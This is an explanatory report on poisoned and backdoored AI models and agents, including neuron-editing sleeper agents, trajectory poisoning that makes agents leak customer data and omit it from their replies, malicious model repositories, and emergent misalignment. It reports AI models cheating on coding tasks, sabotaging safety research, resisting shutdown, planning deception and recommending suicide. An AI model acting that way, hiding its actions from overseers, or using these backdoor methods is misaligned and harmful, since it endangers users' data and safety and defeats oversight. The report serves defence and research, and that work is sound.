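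Checking a model's hash works well against secret replacement, but Suri and colleagues found that many people on Hugging Face choose altered models on purpose. Most of these models are presumably harmless compressed or adapted copies. A malicious one would also pass the hash check, because the user downloads exactly the file its uploader published.

A signature also can't reveal poison that was already in the training data. The publisher would sign the poisoned model in good faith, and every later signature check would pass.

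Semgrep compares the problem to a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler (a program that turns source code into software) that secretly added a backdoor to whatever it built. Reading the source code would not reveal the backdoor. flyingpenguin replies that programmers can detect such a compiler by rebuilding the software independently, and that the equivalent for AI is to retrain a model from verified data. Retraining would show whether the publisher had trained the model as described. But if the data was poisoned, retraining on it would probably reproduce the backdoor. Retraining would also cost far more than most users could afford.

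The two sides disagree most about inspection. Semgrep argues that users can learn almost nothing about how a model will behave from its public weights. flyingpenguin says that every known detection method needs some kind of access to the model, which users of a closed commercial model don't have. One such method checks a model's internal activity for signs that it is about to misbehave. In Anthropic's tests on models with backdoors, it scored above 99% on a measure of how well it ranked bad behaviour above normal behaviour. However, Anthropic had planted those backdoors itself, and a real attacker's might look different. Semgrep is right that inspection can't yet prove a model safe, but people with the weights can still check more than people without them, as flyingpenguin argues.

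### Editing a few neurons

An attacker can get much the same result without any training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent into a "sleeper agent" by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units in a model that each calculate a number and pass it on.

The technique, called Lazarus, uses neurons that are rarely active. Ordinary tasks hardly depend on them, so the edited model still behaves normally in standard safety tests. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the researchers made these neurons detect a trigger and then force the model to write the attacker's command. In one example, the trigger was a change in the date during a routine task. The agent would then download and run the attacker's code with the permissions it already had.

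Microsoft had not seen any attacker use Lazarus. An attacker would need to change the model's stored weights, which they could do by breaking into an account, a storage system or the software that prepares models for release. A company that trains its own model on carefully checked data is therefore still at risk. Data poisoning requires less access but gives the attacker less control over what the model learns.

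Lazarus is also easier to find, provided that the defender has a clean copy for comparison:

change in each weight = weight in the model being checked − weight in the original

Lazarus makes large changes to a small number of weights, whereas legitimate fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model. The most advanced AI agents could spot the Lazarus changes when the researchers asked them to look. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) had laid the groundwork in February for a scanner for open-weight models. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, warned after the Lazarus study that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe", and that detecting edits reliably requires the original weights.

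The comparison would probably detect dataset poisoning less reliably, because training on poisoned examples is likely to change weights throughout the model, much as legitimate fine-tuning does. If a company finds no suspicious cluster of edits, it has good evidence against Lazarus but much weaker evidence against poisoning.

### Real attacks that used files

In November 2026 the security company malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models advertised as "uncensored". ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that three contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script. The other two contained a hidden program for controlling a Windows computer remotely. The word "poisoned" in the headline is misleading, because the instructions were in a template that the user's software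 applies to every prompt, not in anything the models had learned.

People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times, and malspark reported more than 2,400 victims in the headline, which overstates the number of infections. The three models that targeted coding agents accounted for 482 of the downloads, and some of the people who downloaded them may not have used them in an agent. The other 1,946 downloads were of the two models with the hidden Windows program, and copies downloaded before 26 November lacked the part that launched it.

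The scan also can't show that the other repositories are safe. It found malicious material in the files, but it could miss a learned backdoor, which consists of ordinary-looking numbers among a model's billions of weights.

The Miasma worm did more damage. A worm is malicious software that spreads by itself. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* traces this one to an earlier worm from September 2025. On 5 June 2026, someone used a contributor's compromised account to add malicious files to one of Microsoft's public code repositories on GitHub. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) explains that downloading the repository was safe, but opening it in any of four popular programming tools, three of them AI coding tools, ran software that stole credentials.

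Hours later, GitHub's automated systems disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds. Kurmi describes malicious files in only one, though some coverage gives the impression that all 73 were infected. The shutdown cut off access to the repository holding the official tool that developers use to release programs on Microsoft's cloud, and more than 20 developers soon reported that their releases had stopped working.

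Kurmi reports that the wider campaign infected more than 113 repositories belonging to dozens of accounts. This is good evidence of real compromises, although he does not say how many people lost credentials through the Microsoft repository.

Nobody had tampered with a model in this attack. The attackers relied on prompt injection, a written instruction for an AI model to follow, in only one of the four tools. The other three tools ran the malicious software automatically because of settings stored with the project. The victims lost the same kinds of passwords and keys that a poisoned agent could steal, but replacing the model would not have protected them.

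Criminals have little need to poison a model if malicious files work this well. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reports hundreds of malicious entries on Hugging Face and ClawHub, a site for sharing add-ons for agents. Poisoning would become more attractive if those sites and the makers of coding tools got better at blocking such files.

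### Limiting the damage when the model is bad

The expected loss from a backdoor in an agent is roughly:

expected loss = chance that the model writes the attacker's command × chance that the command works × value of what it can reach

Checking data and models reduces the first term. No check is certain to work, so a company also needs to reduce the other two. Pogorelec lists Microsoft's recommendations, which include giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in a sandbox (an environment isolated from the rest of the computer), restricting outgoing network traffic and requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions. Most of these measures would also help against an attack like Miasma, but to different degrees.

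| Measure | Against a poisoned or edited model | Against malicious project files |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Limits what the command can read, change or delete | Limits it equally, if the programming tool has the same narrow permissions |
| Isolated execution | Keeps the command away from the engineer's own files and passwords | Works if the engineer opens the whole project in the sandbox |
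| Restricted network access | Can block the download of more malware and the sending of stolen data | Can block the sending of stolen data, but the software planted in June needed no download |
| Human approval | Gives someone a chance to reject the command | May not help if the tool runs the file automatically |
| Known model origin | Reveals changes made after the publisher signed the model | Doesn't help, because the model is clean |

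Narrow permissions are the best starting point because they work even if nobody notices the attack. An agent that fixes spelling mistakes on a website needs to read and edit the site's text, but it doesn't need to open the customer database or publish software. If its account can't do those things, neither can an attacker's command that the agent runs. Companies can also issue credentials that expire within minutes, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. Kurmi recommends these for publishing software packages, instead of access keys that stay valid for months.

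A sandbox protects only what is outside it. If the engineer copies a cloud password into the sandbox so the agent can test the program, malicious code there can steal it. The agent's finished work also has to leave the sandbox eventually, so Paxton-Fear's model would still have been dangerous in a perfectly isolated environment, because the harm came from the code it wrote. Code from an isolated agent still needs the review and scanning used to catch any insecure program.

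Network restrictions work best as a short list of permitted sites. The attacker's command may still run, but it can't contact a server that isn't on the list. Programmers often need components from new sites, though, so somebody has to maintain the list, and the agent will sometimes fail at legitimate tasks. A company could allow more sites for an agent that works only on public code and fewer for one that handles customers' data.

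Human approval sounds like the strongest safeguard, but it relies on the same kind of people who so readily accepted insecure code from a poisoned assistant. Microsoft's examples of high-impact actions include running commands, which coding agents do constantly. Suppose an engineer approves 200 commands a day for 250 working days, and one of them is malicious:

200 × 250 = 50,000 approvals, one of which matters

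Few people asked to approve every command would read the last as carefully as the first. Approval is more useful if the agent can work freely inside a sandbox and must ask only before actions with lasting effects outside it, such as releasing software or contacting a new site. An engineer might then see five requests a day and have time to read them. Each request also has to show the actual command, since a poisoned model could describe it misleadingly.

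Microsoft advises comparing every checkpoint with the model it is supposed to be based on, before deployment and after each update. A company that checks a model only when first downloading it would miss changes made by an attacker who later breaks into the company's storage.

If an agent runs an attacker's command, the attacker still has any keys it stole after the model is replaced. Kurmi advises anyone who opened an affected repository to treat the whole computer as compromised and to replace every credential it could access. The account used against Microsoft on 5 June had published malicious versions of one of the company's software packages 17 days earlier. Kurmi thinks the attack on 5 June may have been possible because nobody had fully replaced the account's credentials after the first one.

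## Agents that leak private data

A customer-service agent needs access to private data, such as home addresses and past orders. If someone has poisoned its training data, it can send that private data to a criminal while handling the customer's request. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found that poisoning as little as 2% of the training records could make an agent leak users' information more than 80% of the time when a trigger was present. Most of the team worked at ServiceNow, which sells business software that includes AI agents, or at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. They presented a revised version at the ACM CAIS conference in May 2026.

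### How agents learn from earlier agents

A general-purpose language model can hold a conversation, but it may not follow a shop's procedures well, such as confirming who a customer is before changing an order. Developers can improve it by fine-tuning it on records of earlier agents at work. A record lists what the agent saw at each step and what it did next:

record = (what it saw first, what it did), (what it saw next, what it did), …

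The new agent learns to act similarly in similar situations. A large "teacher" model often does the original work, and a smaller, cheaper "student" learns from the records. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out that developers can filter, rebalance and reuse the records, because the teacher finishes its work before the student's training starts. Some developers also use outside records. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained partly on openly available records and partly on the developer's own.

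Boisvert and colleagues tested three ways for an attacker to exploit this process. The attacker can supply poisoned records, for example by adding them to a public dataset. The attacker can also publish a backdoored base model, which a company then fine-tunes on its own clean records. Finally, the attacker can plant instructions in web pages or tools that the teacher uses while the company collects records.

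In the third case, the attacker never touches the company's data. The teacher reads a page with hidden instructions, follows them by sending out private data, and then finishes its task. The effect of this prompt injection might ordinarily end there, but the company is recording the session. If the company keeps every record of a completed task, the student trains on this one too and learns to send out data when it sees the same trigger.

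Training therefore teaches a second agent, the student, to repeat the first agent's mistake. The student needs only the trigger to do so, not the hidden instructions, and it may serve thousands of customers who never visited the original page. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this "environment-mediated poisoning".

An attacker would still have to put the instructions where a company's teacher model will read them, and the model would have to follow them. The researchers placed the instructions themselves, so the experiments don't show how often this would happen on the open web.

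### Leaks in the shop and on the web

The team used two standard tests of agents. The first, τ-bench, simulates customer service at a shop and an airline, with a language model playing the customer. The agent looks up accounts, changes orders and arranges returns. The second, WebArena, gives an agent tasks on imitation websites, such as finding an order's details in a shop's administration pages.

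For the shop, the researchers fine-tuned two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, on about 4,000 records of successfully completed tasks. They varied the share of poisoned records added to this data and tested each model three times on 115 new tasks. The leak rate is the share of tasks with the trigger in which the agent sent out the customer's data.

| Training records | Tasks completed, 3 billion weights | Leak rate, 3 billion weights | Tasks completed, 7 billion weights | Leak rate, 7 billion weights |
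|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 9.0% | – | 22.6% | – |
| Clean | 36.8% | – | 41.7% | – |
| 5% poisoned | 33.0% | 47.0% | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| 25% poisoned | 34.5% | 99.7% | 36.5% | 100% |
| 50% poisoned | 29.6% | 100% | 39.1% | 100% |

With 5% of the records poisoned, the smaller model leaked data in fewer than half of the tasks and the larger one in nearly all of them, so the headline figure of over 80% does not hold for every model.

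Planting instructions in the teacher model's environment worked about as well as supplying poisoned records. The 7-billion-parameter model leaked private data every time when 5% of the shop records came from manipulated sessions. In the web test, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 leaked data 92% of the time with only 2.3% of records from such sessions.

Five per cent of 4,000 is only about 200 records. The study didn't vary the number of poisoned records independently of their share, so it can't show whether 200 would be enough in a dataset a hundred times larger. Pallakonda and colleagues needed several times as many examples to plant a hidden action in a different agent, so the number needed probably depends on the model and the attacker's goal.

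Poisoned records from one industry could also make an agent leak data in an unrelated one. Boisvert and colleagues took the models trained on shop records and tested them as airline agents. With 5% of the shop records poisoned, the 7-billion-parameter model leaked passengers' data 82% of the time, but the smaller model did so only 1% of the time.

Fine-tuning on clean data did little to remove the backdoor. The team started with a model trained on shop records, half of them poisoned, which is a realistic share for an attacker who publishes a model and controls all its training. They then fine-tuned it on up to 5,000 clean records, mostly general examples of tool use with some airline tasks. The leak rate stayed above 90%, and in a similar web test it stayed near 100%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes the same result for BadAgent, an earlier backdoor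 tested on agents that shopped online, browsed the web or operated a computer.

### Whether poisoning makes an agent look better

Boisvert, Puri and Drouin write in their ServiceNow article, *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, that the poisoned agents "didn't just maintain their performance on normal tasks; they improved". The three warn that a developer might choose a poisoned model because it seems better.

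The poisoned models improved only in comparison with models that had no fine-tuning. Those with 7 billion weights completed between 35% and 39% of the shop tasks, compared with 23% before fine-tuning and 42% after fine-tuning on clean records alone. The clean records in their training data explain the gain, and the poisoned ones may have reduced it slightly. In all six comparisons in the table, the poisoned model did worse than the clean one by about 2 to 7 percentage points, although most of these gaps could be due to chance.

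The warning still makes sense for a company that buys records or downloads a model. The company would see its agent complete many more tasks than before, but without a clean version to compare with, it would not notice a loss of a few points.

### Why the customer sees no sign of the leak

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to check the address on an order. The agent looks up the account, sends a copy of the details to the attacker and confirms the address. The customer sees only the conversation, where the answer is correct, and nothing is missing from the account.

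In a sample record from the study, the agent sends out a customer's name, home address, email address, order numbers and the last four digits of a payment card. A criminal couldn't buy anything with those digits, but could quote them to make a fake message from the shop more convincing. If the message arrived weeks later, the customer would have little reason to connect it with a helpful chat.

In the web test, the agent leaked the user's request. That would often be harmless, but people also put confidential material in their requests. The ServiceNow article describes a hypothetical product manager who gives an agent financial projections and a risk assessment and asks for a reply to a competitor's strategy. The agent reads a blog containing the trigger, sends the whole request to an attacker and delivers the finished document a few minutes later.

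An agent can also learn not to report what it has done. Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents with 4 billion and 8 billion weights to send out the user's passwords and keys when a trigger was present. The agents did so in at least 99.6% of the triggered tests, and in the main tests their replies never mentioned the transfer. The unaltered model, when shown the same action and its result, mentioned the transfer in over 90% of its replies. The poisoned agents learned this omission, without any reward for it, from training examples in which the reply described only the legitimate work.

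A company therefore can't rely on asking the agent what it did. It has to check the agent's actions directly, for example in logs of which tools the agent used and where it sent data.

The number of customers affected depends on how often the agent meets the trigger:

customers affected = conversations × share with the trigger × leak rate

If an agent handled 50,000 conversations a month and the trigger appeared in one in 500 of them, it would appear 100 times a month. At a leak rate of 80%, the agent would leak the data of 80 customers a month. The conversation count and trigger frequency are invented, but the leak rate is not. An attacker who chose a more common trigger would get more data but would also give the company more chances to notice.

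### How far the results apply to real agents

An agent that does its job while secretly stealing data is a realistic danger, but the agents in this study failed at most of their tasks. The Llama agent that leaked data 92% of the time completed only 16% of its web tasks. Few companies would use an agent for customer service if it completed only 40% of requests. The experiments show that small models can learn to leak data, but they don't establish how a capable, widely used agent would behave after the same training.

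The results come from models with 3 billion to 8 billion weights, which are small compared with the leading commercial systems. Larger models may be more vulnerable. In the coding-agent experiment by Hu and colleagues, the attack success rate rose from 13% to 52% to 93% as the model grew from 0.6 billion to 1.7 billion to 4 billion weights, with 32 attempts at each prompt. The shop results show a similar difference between two model sizes. Both experiments provide little evidence about models hundreds of times larger, which also go through more safety training.

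Boisvert and colleagues used only fine-tuning, but many developers follow it with reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to remove the backdoor, and might even reinforce it, because an agent can leak data and still succeed at the task. Hu and colleagues' results support the claim that the backdoor would survive. The attack's success rate on their largest model was 91.3% before reinforcement learning on clean tasks and 92.7% afterwards.

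The customers were simulated, and the team used no real personal data. Real customers change their minds, leave conversations unfinished and ask about things outside the test, so the trigger might appear in situations unlike those in the training records. The airline results suggest that a larger model would still often leak data, but the airline test was also a simulation, built in the same way as the shop test.

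The agents also had a tool that could send data to an outside address. The researchers added this ability to the web agent because they considered it natural for such agents. The same narrow permissions that limit a coding agent would block the leak measured here. For example, a shop's agent that can only read the current customer's account and reply in the chat has no such tool. However, companies often want agents to send emails, book deliveries or update other firms' systems, which all require sending data out.

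The safeguards that Boisvert and colleagues tested did not reliably stop the leaks. Pallakonda and colleagues had better results with a monitor that checks each action before the agent's software carries it out. It caught every attempt to send out credentials and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate actions. But every malicious action in the test was the same command in a different conversation, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would recognise other kinds of leak. The legitimate actions were also limited to a programmer's commands. In customer service, a monitor would have to distinguish between sending a customer's address to a delivery firm, which may be part of the job, and sending it to a thief.

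There appears to be no confirmed public case of a company's agent leaking customers' data because someone had poisoned its training. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found that 14 covered backdoors, but they caution that these counts reflect what has been published, not how often attacks happen. A leak would also be hard to trace to poisoned training, because a company that found its customers' data for sale would probably look first for a stolen password or a hacked database, and might never test the agent.

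If the company did trace the leak to the agent, it would have to work out from its logs which customers were affected and warn them. Little research addresses this stage. Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued 452 safeguards and classed only two of them as recovery measures.

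## Narrow bad training data that makes a model misbehave broadly

Agents trained on poisoned shop records also leaked airline passengers' data, but this was still behaviour they had learned from the records. A model can pick up bad behaviour that its training examples don't contain. After researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, it suggested expired medicine to a bored user and wrote that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving or harming its users.

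### The insecure-code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests that didn't mention security, each answered with vulnerable code and no warning or explanation. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks.

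The team also asked eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question many times, used a second model to score the answers for harm, and left out incoherent answers. Surprisingly, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The team chose questions that leave a lot of room for a bad answer, so these rates don't describe everyday use. They also caution that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

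Three comparisons helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they did not misbehave broadly. The insecure-code models mostly kept refusing harmful requests, yet gave harmful answers to innocent ones.

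### Harm the attacker did not plan

Suppose an attacker poisons a company's coding assistant so that it writes a flaw the attacker can exploit later. If the assistant also becomes misaligned, it may give dangerous advice to an employee who asks about a medical problem, even though this doesn't help the attacker. The company could not foresee this by reading the poisoned examples, because they contain only code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in a survey also failed to predict this kind of broad misalignment.

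The side effect could also expose the attack. If a model gave harmful answers to 20% of open questions, the chance that a tester who asked ten of them would see at least one harmful answer is:

1 − 0.8^10 = 89%

Safety tests can miss this broad misbehavior if they use the wrong kind of question. Many check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the models trained on insecure code mostly did refuse them. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran a standard test of this kind on a model trained on risky financial advice and saw no strong sign of misalignment.

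Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) warn in the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that an attacker could create a broadly misaligned model through a developer's fine-tuning service, using data that is wrong but looks innocuous. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in the Anthropic study *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

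### Misbehaviour that appears only in some contexts

Betley and colleagues trained models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. Such a trigger would remove the attacker's risk of early discovery.

A model can learn a trigger that nobody chose. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for one type of dish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to the usual questions. When the team reworded three of these questions to mention a related subject, 1.4% to 8.7% of the answers were harmful, although the questions had nothing to do with cooking.

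They also mixed the original insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The table shows how often the resulting models gave harmful answers to the eight questions, first as usually worded and then with an added instruction to format the answer like code.

| Model | Insecure code in the data | Usual form | Laid out like code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
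| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained even when insecure code made up 5% of the data, though a developer who tested only the usual form would think the clean data had solved the problem. This matters for poisoning because an attacker's examples are nearly always mixed with a larger amount of good data. However, Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, and 5% is far more than most attackers could control in pretraining.

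The same team repeated the comparison in which users asked for insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 again gave almost no harmful answers to the usual questions, but 7.1% of its answers were harmful when the questions stated a similar teaching purpose. The figure was 0.3% for GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment. A legitimate reason in the training data therefore reduces the effect but doesn't always remove it.

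### Why the misbehaviour spreads

Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intent behind the examples matters more than the code. Giving someone insecure code without a warning looks malicious unless they asked for it, as a teacher might. Evans, a member of the team, adds in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the training pushes the model towards malice in one area and nothing pushes it to behave well elsewhere. This would explain why adding ordinary conversations to the training data suppresses harmful answers to ordinary questions.

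Wang and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many personas, including villains and people who give bad advice as a joke. If all the fine-tuning examples are bad advice, strengthening one of these personas reduces the training error. The persona then affects the model's answers on other subjects.

To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They found features that became more active after fine-tuning and picked the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest responded mainly to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and suppressing it in misaligned models made such answers rarer. Some reasoning models, which write out intermediate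 steps before answering, mentioned adopting a "bad boy persona".

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Amplifying a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The team searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

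Both teams changed such features directly and saw the behaviour change, which is good evidence that the features can cause misalignment. The evidence that fine-tuning simply switches on one evil character is weaker, because in Wang and colleagues' tests different datasets produced different patterns of misbehaviour, and none matched the pattern from any single feature.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that a model misbehaves most on questions that resemble its fine-tuning data. They reject the idea of a general evil persona. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity on each of 822 prompts was from its average activity on the training examples. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset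 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Rewriting the training data in a different format but with the same content roughly halved the misalignment rate on average.

They also tested whether misaligned models share one internal pattern that defenders could remove. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own pattern lowered the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the pattern found in a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%. This contradicts earlier evidence from Soligo and colleagues that models trained on different datasets converge on the same pattern, although most of that agreement may come from datasets with a similar format.

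The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer of each model that gave the best result. Their comparison with a real persona also gave mixed results. When they instructed unaltered models to act evil, closeness to the training data made little difference on average, but in one of the four models it mattered as much as it did after fine-tuning.

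Soligo and colleagues studied why models learn to misbehave broadly when narrow misbehaviour would be enough. They got models to learn only the narrow behaviour by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs. But broad misbehaviour fitted the training data better and was less sensitive to small disturbances, so ordinary training tends to produce it first.

These accounts are partly compatible, because fine-tuning could strengthen a persona that is most active when a question resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn such "conditional personas". *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions will get bad answers afterwards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that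 each explanation rests on different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test them fairly against one another.

### How often the effect appears

In the first study, the effect was nearly absent in weaker models. The most affected open-weight model was misaligned only 6% of the time, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). That project's new datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice produced rates of up to 40%. The effect appeared in three families of models, even in a model with only 500 million weights. Wang and colleagues got similar results with bad advice on eight subjects, from law to car maintenance. *Thought Crime* (2025) extended the finding to reasoning models, some of which resisted being shut down and planned to deceive users.

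Domingues and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 questions about eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out questions on the same subject as the training data. Their score measures how much of the possible increase in misbehaviour occurred:

score = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A model that went from 20% to 60% would score 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to model size. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect reduced ability. The Qwen model has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method may have changed too little of it to have much effect.

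The original insecure-code dataset produced an average of 0% harmful answers to the original eight questions across these eight models. Yet discrimination, one of the behaviours in the larger test, scored 0.18. The 20% measured in GPT-4o therefore doesn't apply to every model, and a model that gives no harmful answers to those eight questions may still be harmful in other ways. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

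The share of bad data also matters. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in datasets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was bad (1,500 examples), but for code it appeared at 75% (4,500 examples). By comparison, 50 to 90 examples were enough to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch languages after a trigger. Wang's datasets were all the same size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of bad examples from the effect of their share. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half the training data was ordinary chat, and only one of six fine-tuned models showed a clear effect, at 18%.

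An attacker who can add only a few hundred examples to a large dataset is therefore much more likely to plant a narrow backdoor than to make the whole model visibly misaligned. Visible misalignment is a greater danger for a company that fine-tunes a model on a small dataset from a single bad source.

### Whether further training reverses it

Wang and colleagues found the effect easy to reverse. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced harmful answers to 0.1%. Training on good health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%, even though the advice was unrelated to programming. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original level.

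Rao and colleagues at first saw an even faster recovery. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Just 40 safe examples sharply reduced the harmful answers, and the model seemed to resist a second round of bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the team matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could make the model misaligned again. The result comes from one model, but it shows that a superficial feature such as answer length can make a repair look more effective than it is.

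A repair can also leave misbehaviour that ordinary questions don't reveal. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned GPT-4o models on 10,000 helpful conversations. Harmful answers to the usual questions almost disappeared, but when the questions resembled the coding tasks, 0.41% of answers were still harmful, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Although the retraining helped a lot, a service that answers millions of questions could still produce many harmful replies. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can even help to create a backdoor.

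A company that suspects that its fine-tuning data is bad would do better to return to the model it had before fine-tuning and train it again without the suspect examples. If it has to repair the model instead, it should test the repaired model with both ordinary questions and questions that resemble the bad data. Looking inside the model may also help, because in Wang and colleagues' experiments the toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the model still scored 0% on the harmful-answer test.

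### Experiments and released products

None of these studies traces misbehaviour in a released product to narrow bad training data. Researchers created nearly all the misaligned models on purpose, usually with examples written by another AI model. Wang and colleagues also tried incorrect answers written by people, and these caused broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with.

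The evidence closest to real use comes from developers' own tests. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes an experimental Anthropic model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. When Anthropic had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it attempted sabotage. The model had learned to cheat while training on the tasks themselves, not from poisoned data. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o, used only for internal evaluations, to answer every request, and it began recommending suicide to users who had not mentioned it. Fine-tuning on harmless text written by people made this worse.
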